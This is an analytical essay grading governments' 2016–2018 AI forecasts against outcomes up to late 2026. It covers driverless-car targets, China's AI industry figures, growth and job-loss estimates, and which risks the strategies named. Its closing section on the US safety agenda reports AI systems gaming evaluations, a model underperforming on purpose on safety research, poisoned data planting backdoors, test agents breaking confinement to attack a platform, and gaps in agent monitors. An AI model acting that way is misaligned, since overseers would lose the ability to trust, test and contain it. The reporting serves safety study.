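The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* said the government wanted "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021". This wording makes the aim a target. CIHT, an institution for transport professionals, reports in *Industrial Strategy favours future mobility* that the Industrial Strategy, which is in the core set, repeated the aim a few days later. Ministers could change the law, but they had little control over whether anyone could build the cars.

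They also described different things. The UK government's *Building the new economy*, a briefing on the Budget, describes cars without a "human safety operator", a term for someone who supervises a test. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, told a television interviewer that the objective was to have fully driverless cars "in use" by 2021, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). RAND's *Driverless Cars* (2017) interpreted the reforms as allowing companies to test such cars by 2021 without an operator inside or outside.

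Hammond's words support the stricter reading, so it is fair to count the target as met only if, by 31 December 2021, members of the public could use a car on ordinary British roads with nobody responsible for driving it. They could not do so by that date, or by March 2023, the deadline if Mullins's margin of 30 percent adds about 15 months.

Some doubted the target from the start. The Conversation's *UK's driverless cars stuck on testing roundabout* quoted the transport ministry's hope of self-driving cars "in as little as three years" and criticised its policy as unclear. The date later slipped to 2025. The UK government's 2022 paper *CAM 2025* offered £100 million for research to support commercial deployment and a system for assuring safety.

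Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The part of the Act on passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, with a permit scheme that allows driverless trials (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). An operator in London needs a permit from the national government and the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. By early September, no operator there had completed even the first stage.

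Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but by a different legal route. TfL licensed their vehicles as ordinary private hire cars, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey. According to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), the trial is limited to 15 vehicles and one year. *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) nevertheless called it London's first self-driving taxi service, so someone relying on headlines could record the British target as met.

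The law only partly explains the delay. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also blames infighting at TfL, technical hiccups and a power struggle in City Hall. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that TfL had promised guidance on when it would consent but had given no date for publishing it. The committee had also heard of vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres, and was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London. As of 1 November, the London cars still had drivers, and the government planned its full rules for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

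### Where the cars do run

The British date of 2021 was plausible for the technology, since driverless cars were on public roads elsewhere by then. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides with no one in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

Expansion took much longer. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counted 15 American metropolitan areas. Seven weeks earlier, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) had counted 14 cities after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together over half the fleet, but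 only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

Waymo has borrowed $5 billion and plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, DiMauro reported. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Reaching 8,000 would mean adding almost 400 cars a week from mid-October, so these plans deserve the same caution as a government ministry's plans.

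China also has driverless services in several cities. Baidu began charging for rides with no one in the driver's seat in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote in October 2026 that no such passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

### Dates in Asia

In its 2020 plan, the Chinese ministry asked for a vehicle computing platform that would "support highly autonomous driving (HA level)". HA is the fourth step on a Chinese scale and roughly matches level 4. This was a much weaker target than a car that could drive itself at that level. Baidu was already offering public rides in Beijing in October 2020, with safety drivers on board.

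Other Asian governments put their dates mostly in transport policies outside the core set. Japan's official 2017 roadmap set a target of 2020 for driverless transport services in limited areas, and of around 2020 for level 3 cars on motorways. Honda began leasing 100 level 3 cars in March 2021. In May 2023 the small town of Eiheiji started a level 4 service, with carts that follow a two-kilometre path at about the speed of a bicycle. Singapore's transport minister announced in November 2017 that driverless buses would serve three new districts from 2022. The government did not choose operators for the first of these, Punggol, until September 2025. Rides there were planned from early 2026, initially with a safety operator on board. In October 2019 South Korea's President Moon Jae-in set a target of 2027 for fully self-driving cars on the country's main roads.

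The delays here run from the last day of the target year.

| Government and date | Target | What happened | Delay in years | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Cars without a human operator in use by 2021 | None by 5 December 2026 | 4.9 and growing | Miss, too early |
| United Kingdom, 2017 (RAND's reading) | Companies can test such cars by 2021 | Permit scheme from May 2026 | 4.4 | Miss, too early |
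| China, 2017 | Platform that supports level 4 by 2020 | Supervised rides in 2020, driverless paid rides in August 2022 | 0 or 1.6 | Partial hit |
| Japan, 2017 | Level 3 on motorways by about 2020 | March 2021 | 0.2 | Partial hit |
| Japan, 2017 | Driverless services in limited areas by 2020 | May 2023 | 2.4 | Miss, too early |
| Singapore, 2017 | Driverless buses in three districts from 2022 | First rides planned for early 2026, with a safety operator | More than 3 | Miss, too early |
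| South Korea, 2019 | Fully self-driving cars on main roads by 2027 | Period still running | None yet | Not yet due |

Japan missed by less partly because its targets were smaller. Its roadmap called only for a driverless service in a limited area, and a cart on a fixed path through a small town counts as one.

### Why rare events made driving slow

In a case study in its 2016 survey, the National Science and Technology Council reported an expert consensus that automated vehicles would "eventually" be safer than human drivers and might "someday" prevent most road deaths. It gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. But the council's explanation of why progress would be hard has held up well.

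American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles, and the National Science and Technology Council called matching this rate with self-driving cars "a formidable challenge". The Council pointed out that the task has no short description, because driving includes handling events such as a flat tyre or having to cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Each such case is rare, but a car must handle a great many of them to fail as rarely as people do. Systems that learn from examples are less reliable in cases unlike their training data, and the data lack these rare cases.

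Suppose a self-driving car can meet 1,000 kinds of odd situation, each of which comes up on average once in 100 million miles. The car will then meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles will have met only about 95 kinds, since the chance of having met any particular one is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Even if its developers have solved every problem they have seen, a car will still meet a new kind of situation about every 110,000 miles.

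Testing is slow for the same reason. If deaths occur at random at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is *e*^(−*λm*). To be 95 percent confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, a company that has had no deaths needs

*m* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, and four thousand cars would take four months. But regulators want evidence of safety before they let a company put thousands of cars on the road, and a major change to the software may mean starting the mileage count again. The council's proposal that companies share safety data was a partial remedy, since the car industry had no system like aviation's for reporting incidents and near misses. The US road-safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated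 driving in June 2021, nearly five years after the proposal.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 was the kind of case the council had in mind. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, usually the safe response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

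Tolerance for error helps to explain why AI systems that write text spread faster than driverless vehicles, although China's State Council had described the vehicles as the nearer prospect. A chatbot that invents one legal citation in a hundred is still useful to a lawyer who checks its work, but a car that makes a dangerous mistake once in a hundred trips is useless because its passenger has no chance to check.

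Waymo and its rivals partly avoided the problem by choosing where to drive. They map a city in detail, keep the cars inside a boundary and have staff who can advise a car when it gets stuck. This removes many rare cases, but companies have to prepare and test the service again in each new city, so success in Phoenix did not bring driverless cars to London.

The council published its account of rare events thirteen months before the British Budget, so the British government could have read in another government's report why four years was unlikely to be enough. Under the rule for omissions, that is enough to count against the British date.

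## Forecasts of growth, industry size and jobs

Many of the economic forecasts in the strategies are hard to score because they describe things that government statisticians do not measure, such as the size of an industry with no agreed boundary or the extra growth that AI alone would bring.

### China's targets for its AI industry

In 2017, China's State Council set targets for the country's "core" AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. According to DigiChina's translation, it wanted related industries to exceed 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same years. The core targets require growth of about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030.

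The State Council gave no starting figure, so nobody could tell in 2017 how ambitious its first target was. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an iiMedia Research estimate of 15.2 billion yuan, which meant the industry would have to more than double every year to reach the target. Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) cited a document released at a robotics conference that put 2017 output above 70 billion yuan, in which case growth of 29 percent a year would have been enough.

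Estimates for 2020 differ almost as widely. The lowest is the Internet Society of China's forecast of 71 billion yuan, in Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The consultancy Deloitte (2021) expected 205.8 billion for 2021 after 30 percent growth, which implies about 158 billion for 2020. Xinhua (2021) reported a figure of 303.1 billion from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, and Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) gives 325.1 billion.

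The ministry's own figures start much lower. A vice minister put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). CAICT's total grew 15.1 percent in 2020, so its 2019 total must have been about 263 billion, five times its parent ministry's figure. By June 2022 the minister put the industry at more than 400 billion, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). Steady growth between the ministry's two figures would give 143 billion for 2020 if the second describes the end of 2021, or 116 billion if it describes June 2022.

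| Who made the estimate | AI industry in 2020, billion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| Internet Society of China (forecast from 2019) | 71 |
| Industry ministry (interpolated) | 116 to 143 |
| Deloitte (implied) | 158 |
| CAICT | 303 |
| Shenzhen AI Industry Association | 325 |

One reason for the spread is that Chinese institutions kept redefining the industry. Zhu, Geng and He (2026) trace the changes in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. In 2018 a standards institute divided the industry into core, associated and derivative businesses. A 2021 white paper divided it into a foundation layer of computing power and data, a technology layer of algorithms, and an application layer. In 2024 the ministry used four layers: foundation, frameworks, models and applications. Neither of the later schemes has a layer called "core", so anyone who announces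 the size of the core industry must decide what to include.

Zhu and his co-authors define the industry broadly. They count chip design and manufacturing and basic software as part of its core, and their data services include e-books, online music, films and games. A company outside the listed industries can also qualify if its description of its main business contains one of 110 keywords, such as "blockchain" or "wearable products", and officials confirm that it belongs. They measure operating revenue, which counts some work twice. If a chipmaker sells a chip for 10 yuan to a server maker, which sells the finished server for 15 yuan, their combined revenue is 25 yuan, although the server is worth 15.

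### Three times the target

Every official figure for 2025 is far above the target of 400 billion. In December 2025 the ministry put the core industry above 1 trillion (Xinhua, *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025*, 2025), and in March 2026 the minister raised this to more than 1.2 trillion (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). CAICT then gave the same 1.2 trillion for the whole AI industry, including applications (Xinhua, *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct*, 2026). On 2 December 2026 a ministry official again used the figure for the "core" industry (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). Official sources therefore now seem to give the core industry and the whole industry the same size.

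CAICT's breakdown allows a stricter count. Applications made up 55 percent of the total (about 660 billion yuan), the foundation layer 38 percent (about 456 billion), and models and frameworks 7 percent (about 84 billion). Without applications, the industry comes to 540 billion yuan, which passes the 2025 target but is only about half the 2030 target. Models and frameworks alone, the part most people would call AI, fall far short of both targets.

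Other narrow counts suggest a similar result. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) put the industry at nearly 200 billion yuan in 2021, about half of what the minister announced the following June. Global Times' *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023) reports a ministry official's figure of more than 500 billion for 2022, but also a state research institute's forecast of only 600 billion for 2026, after growth of 24.8 percent a year. At that rate, 500 billion would have grown to more than 1.2 trillion by 2026, so the institute probably started from 200 to 250 billion. At the same rate, iResearch's 2021 figure would have reached about 485 billion in 2025.

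The State Council does not seem to have overestimated the industry. It is much less clear that the council underestimated it threefold, because some of the growth came from counting more things as part of the industry. CAICT's totals for 2020 and 2025 imply growth of 32 percent a year, well above the 22 percent that the targets required. The ministry's totals imply 69 percent a year since 2019, which is hard to believe if the definition of the industry stayed the same. In the one region where Zhu and his co-authors tried their method, revenue grew 11.6 percent in 2024 and profits fell.

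The size of related industries is even harder to measure, because there is no agreement on what to include. Zhu and colleagues leave the industries that use AI for later, "when conditions mature". The closest official measure is the share of manufacturers that have adopted AI, which Xinhua reported was more than 30 percent of those above a minimum size by the end of 2025. A factory that uses AI to inspect its products counts as an adopter, but it would make little sense to count all of its sales as part of a related industry.

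In the grades below, the strict definition is the ministry's narrow count for 2020 and CAICT's total excluding applications for later years. The loose definition is whatever officials counted.

| Chinese target | Strict definition | Loose definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core industry above 150 billion yuan by 2020 | Partial hit: probably reached during 2021 | Hit: 303 billion |
| Core industry above 400 billion by 2025 | Hit: about 540 billion | Hit: 1.2 trillion |
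| Core industry above 1 trillion by 2030 | Not yet due | Hit, five years early |
| Related industries above 1 trillion by 2020 and 5 trillion by 2025 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Related industries above 10 trillion by 2030 | Not yet due, and nobody measures it | Not yet due, and nobody measures it |

### Growth figures borrowed from consultancies

Several governments took their estimates of AI's economic effect from Accenture or PwC, two firms that sell advice on adopting AI. In their 2017 review, Hall and Pesenti wrote that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035 and raise annual growth from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. NITI Aayog's figures for India were $957 billion by 2035 and an extra 1.3 percentage points of annual growth. Both sets of figures come from Accenture, which worked with the consultancy Frontier Economics on estimates for twelve rich countries, published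 in 2016, and added India a year later.

The White House's December report repeated the same 2016 study's estimate that AI could double annual growth in those twelve countries by 2035. It also cited a study finding that industrial robots added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, or just over a tenth of total growth. To double growth, AI would have to contribute about nine times as much as the robots did, relative to the rest of growth.

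PwC's best-known forecast is that AI could make world output up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, larger in 2030. Its figure for Britain was 10.3 percent, or £232 billion, and the government's Industrial Strategy cited the £232 billion as "one estimate". The United Arab Emirates expects 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth by 2031. That figure may be based on PwC's 2018 estimate for the Emirates, which was a similar $96 billion in 2030.

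Accenture's model starts from the usual way of accounting for growth:

growth of output = growth of *A* + *α* × growth of capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *A* is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Accenture treated AI as a new factor of production that would automate some work, make existing workers and machines more productive, and spread innovation between industries. It then projected output to 2035 with and without AI, and £630 billion is the difference for Britain. The British economy produced about £1.8 trillion in 2016. Growing at 2.5 percent a year without AI, it would reach about £2.9 trillion in 2035, so Accenture predicted that AI would make it roughly 22 percent larger.

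PwC put its estimates of AI's effects on productivity and consumer demand into a general-equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. More than half of its $15.7 trillion came from people buying better and more personalised products, and the rest from higher productivity. Both firms' results depend heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which nobody could have measured in 2017.

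Statisticians will not be able to verify these figures even in 2030 or 2035, because they will observe only the economy with AI, not the same economy without it. India's economy, for example, grew by well over $1 trillion between 2017 and 2025, more than the $957 billion Accenture forecast that AI would add, but almost none of that growth was due to AI. PwC warned that the effect might not show up in growth statistics, since wars, trade policy or a financial crisis could hide it.

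Growth rates are easier to check. If British growth is near 3.9 percent in the mid-2030s, Accenture's forecast will look accurate, whether or not AI caused the growth. The early signs are poor, as Britain grew by a little over 1 percent in both 2024 and 2025, about half the rate Accenture expected without AI.

| Borrowed forecast | Used by | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could double annual growth by 2035 (Accenture) | United States, 2016 | Not yet due | Growth rates can be checked in 2035 |
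| British growth could rise from 2.5 to 3.9 percent by 2035 (Accenture) | United Kingdom, 2017 | Not yet due | Same |
| AI could add £630 billion by 2035 (Accenture) | United Kingdom, 2017 | Cannot be scored | Needs the path without AI |
| AI could add £232 billion by 2030 (PwC) | United Kingdom, 2017 | Cannot be scored | Same |
| AI could add $957 billion by 2035 (Accenture) | India, 2018 | Cannot be scored | Same |
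| AI will add 335 billion dirhams by 2031 (source uncertain) | United Arab Emirates | Cannot be scored | Same |

### What later economists expect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far smaller figure in 2024 with a much simpler method. For modest changes, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu took 19.9 percent of work as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of it within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. Savings of 27 percent on labour costs came to 14.4 percent of total costs, so

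0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 percent over a whole decade. To get a gain of 22 percent from the same formula, AI would have to cut costs by 44 percent in half of all work.

That is a useful check on Accenture, but Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of the AI available in 2023 and earlier. Systems that can finish a day's programming unaided may affect much more than 4.6 percent of work. Later estimates are higher. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to make the US economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years in the countries best placed to benefit, including the United States and Britain. Over a decade that adds up to 4 to 14 percent. PwC's forecast of 10.3 percent for Britain falls inside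 that range, but its date of 2030 looks much too early.

In 2016 the White House thought it "plausible" that measured productivity growth would pick up in the coming years. American labour productivity had grown by only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. It grew by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025, on a slightly different measure, so the forecast was right about the direction. It is not clear that AI was responsible. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in early 2026 by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect from AI on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

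### Why one study found 47 percent and another 9

The White House cited two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation, 47 percent and 9 percent. Both came from researchers who were trying to measure nearly the same thing.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the higher estimate in 2013. They and a group of AI researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using features such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity a job needs, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers. They thought these occupations might become automatable over "a decade or two". They were estimating what machines could technically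 do and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced the lower figure for the OECD in 2016. They used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks, which differ even among people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, which puts all of them at high risk. But in the survey, only 24 percent of these clerks could do their job without working in a group or dealing with people face to face.

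Both studies counted jobs as high-risk only if they scored above 70 percent, and this cutoff magnifies the difference between their results. Frey and Osborne's occupations mostly scored near the top or the bottom of the scale. When Arntz and her co-authors scored individual workers, most landed in the middle, where much of the job could be automated but some of it could not, so few exceeded the cutoff. A worker whose score drops from 90 percent to 60 percent is no longer counted as high-risk, although more than half of what they do is still at risk.

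The lower figure is the better estimate of how many jobs might disappear completely, but it can understate how many people might lose work. If software does half the tasks in an office of ten people, no job has been fully automated, but the manager may need only five or six people.

### The 83 percent

The White House combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with wage data and wrote in a report that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. The figure was 31 percent for jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent for those paying more. This became one of the report's most quoted findings.

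The chart probably contains a mistake. Its title describes the numbers as shares of jobs, but its axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation", which is a different quantity. A median probability of 83 percent means that half the jobs in the group have a probability at least that high.

Arithmetic supports the axis label, which gives the three numbers as median probabilities. If they were shares of jobs, their weighted average should match Frey and Osborne's 47 percent for the whole economy. That would require only about a third of American jobs to pay under $20 an hour. Well over half did in 2010, the year of the wage data, when the median wage was about $16. The Council of Economic Advisers, which did the calculation, had also presented the same numbers as median probabilities in February 2016. The wage groups still rank in the same order, but the 83 percent figure should not be cited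 as a share of jobs.

The White House expected AI to continue "skill-biased" change over the following decade, lowering demand for less-skilled workers and doing little harm to the highly skilled. Its reason was that AI still could not match human creativity, judgment or social intelligence. Citing an OECD study, it reported that 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

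### Language models changed the order

With general-purpose models, part of that explanation no longer applied. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied which tasks a person could finish in half the time with a language model's help and no loss of quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half. Better-paid workers and those with degrees were generally more exposed. Writing, programming and analysis are mostly office work, while cooks and cleaners mostly do physical work that robots still do badly.

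Exposure to AI does not always lead to job loss. A lawyer who can write drafts in half the time might be dismissed or might take on more clients. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) builds on an older framework in which computers replace workers in some occupations and make others more productive, depending on the tasks. The council used the difficulty of the exposed tasks to try to distinguish workers who might be replaced from those who might become more productive. According to Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*, it found that 20 percent of workers were in highly exposed occupations. About half of these, or 10 percent of the workforce, had relatively easy tasks and so might be replaced. The council still thought that AI might favour well-educated workers, so its view had changed less than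 one would expect from the exposure figures alone.

Other forecasters asked a chatbot instead of human experts. HELP Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) describes how staff on the US Senate's health, education and labor committee gave ChatGPT official job descriptions and asked which tasks machines could do. The resulting estimate put nearly 100 million American jobs at risk over ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast-food and counter workers and 64 percent of accountants. This is weak evidence. ChatGPT was presumably trained on Frey and Osborne's work and thousands of articles about it, so its agreement with older forecasts is not independent.

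### What payrolls show

The clearest sign of job losses comes from payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study using data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, so struggling companies do not explain it. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work and did not appear where they mostly use it as an aid.

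Something else may still have caused part of the drop. Technology companies hired far too many people in 2021 and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The researchers found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies, but young programmers and call-centre staff may have been vulnerable for other reasons too.

Two studies from the same year found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours hardly changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of jobs in the United States had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than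 when the internet was new, and that the faster change had started before ChatGPT.

These results are compatible. A 13 percent relative fall among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations affects a small part of the workforce and would barely change a national total. The Danish records ended in 2024, before agents were common, so they are weak evidence of what agents will do. American unemployment was below 5 percent when the White House published its report and was still about 4.4 percent in December 2025. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

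Between 2020 and 2023, wages rose faster for low-paid Americans than for better-paid ones, enough to reverse roughly a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980. The main cause was a shortage of workers after the pandemic, so these gains aren't evidence that AI helped low-paid workers. They are an example of how easily another event can upset a forecast about technology.

### Drivers, cleaners and philosophers

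The White House made its own estimate of how many driving jobs automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter. It took six groups of drivers, covering 3.7 million jobs, and gave each a range for the share affected, based on the drivers' other duties. The range was 80 to 100 percent for heavy trucks but only 30 to 40 percent for school buses, whose drivers also have to look after the children. The total was between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs, more than half of them in heavy trucks.

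The White House did not subtract new jobs from this number, and it warned that the changes could take "years or decades". The estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of exposure, but it cannot be scored as a forecast. The effect on truckers has been tiny so far. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to more than 2 million by 2023. In ride-hailing, Waymo has 4,000 cars, compared with hundreds of thousands of human drivers.

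The same White House report has been more accurate in predicting that automation would affect drivers before housecleaners, because "clean the house" is a vaguer instruction than a journey to a fixed address. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, while household robots remain unreliable. The report also predicted more work in producing data for AI and a need for philosophers to help with ethical questions. China now has a data-labelling network covering 39 cities, according to Xinhua, and some AI companies employ philosophers.

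Its forecast that creative work would be safe from automation now looks wrong, since AI models can write, draw and compose. Frey and Osborne had made the same assumption when they treated originality as a barrier to automation, though they were right that dexterity was one.

The table has separate grades for direction, size and timing because a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the others. The White House expected skill-biased change over a decade that ends on 20 December 2026.

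| White House claim, December 2016 | Direction | Size | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 percent of jobs at risk within a decade or two (borrowed) | Partial hit: losses among young workers in some exposed jobs | Cannot be scored: risk is not a count of losses | Not yet due: two decades end in 2033 |
| 9 percent of jobs at risk of disappearing completely (borrowed) | Partial hit, for the same reason | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored: no date |
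| Low-paid work under the most pressure in the decade ahead | Miss: language models affect better-paid office work more | Miss: too high for low-paid jobs, too low for well-paid ones | Partial hit: measurable effects came only late in the decade |
| 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs threatened or altered | Partial hit: robotaxis do some of this work | Cannot be scored: no date | Cannot be scored: "years or decades" |
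| Drivers affected before housecleaners | Hit | None given | Hit |
| Work needing creativity or dexterity stays in demand | Partial hit: right about dexterity only | None given | Partial hit |
| Productivity growth may pick up | Hit, though AI may not be the cause | None given | Hit |

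## The risks they named and the risks they left out

Governments wrote about other dangers besides job losses. The table below covers fifteen risks that mattered by December 2026 and five documents that discuss risk at length. "Developed" means that the document explains how the harm could come about or proposes a specific response, and "mentioned" means that it only names the risk. "Absent" means that the document does not treat the risk as a danger in its passages on jobs, ethics, safety, security or the environment. A risk marked "absent" may still be mentioned elsewhere in a long report.

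| Risk | US survey, 2016 | US research plan, 2016 | China, 2017 | France, 2018 | UK Lords, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Developed | Developed |
| Bias | Developed | Developed | Absent | Developed | Developed |
| Opacity | Developed | Developed | Mentioned | Developed | Developed |
| Job loss | Developed | Mentioned | Developed | Developed | Developed |
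| Weapons | Developed | Absent | Absent | Developed | Developed |
| Cyberattack | Developed | Developed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Developed |
| Accidents | Developed | Developed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Developed |
| Fabricated media | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developed |
| Election interference | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developed |
| Copyright in training data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
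| Harm to children from chatbots | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Biological misuse | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Energy use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developed | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Developed | Developed |
| Loss of control | Developed | Developed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Most of the risks the strategies left out, including copyright disputes, faked recordings, chatbots that harm children and advice on making a pathogen, come from machines that write, draw, talk or explain. Most governments expected machines that recognise and sort, and they covered the dangers of those machines thoroughly. For example, software that sorts job applicants can be biased and opaque and can mishandle private data, and four of the five documents cover all three problems.

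### The American safety agenda of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council made safety and security one of the seven priorities in its research plan. Many of the dangers it listed were still mostly theoretical.

Goal misspecification means that a programmer gives a system a goal that differs from what the programmer wants. In its companion survey, the National Science and Technology Council quoted an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that had appeared four months earlier. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its vision, cover the messes, or hide from people who could point out new ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is another form of goal misspecification, because developers reward the test score but want the ability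 it is meant to measure.

The council used "emergent behaviour" to mean behaviour that is hard to predict because a system keeps learning after its release. OpenAI (2026) described similarly unexpected behaviour in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. On matched coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when they presented it as safety research. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during training, before release, so the council was right that learning would produce surprises but expected them at a later stage.

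The council also warned that attackers could compromise a system by "contaminating" its training data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that in small models, mixing in more good data, an obvious remedy, could make the problem worse. Poisoned examples that had little effect alone could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger, once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples.

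Confinement means keeping a system contained while people are still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, so this was also a case of goal misspecification.

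One design in the plan paired the working AI with a separate monitor that would judge its actions. Companies now use such monitors, but their coverage has gaps. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring and found that some training runs were not monitored when its test began. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it has since extended the system to all training runs of its most capable models.

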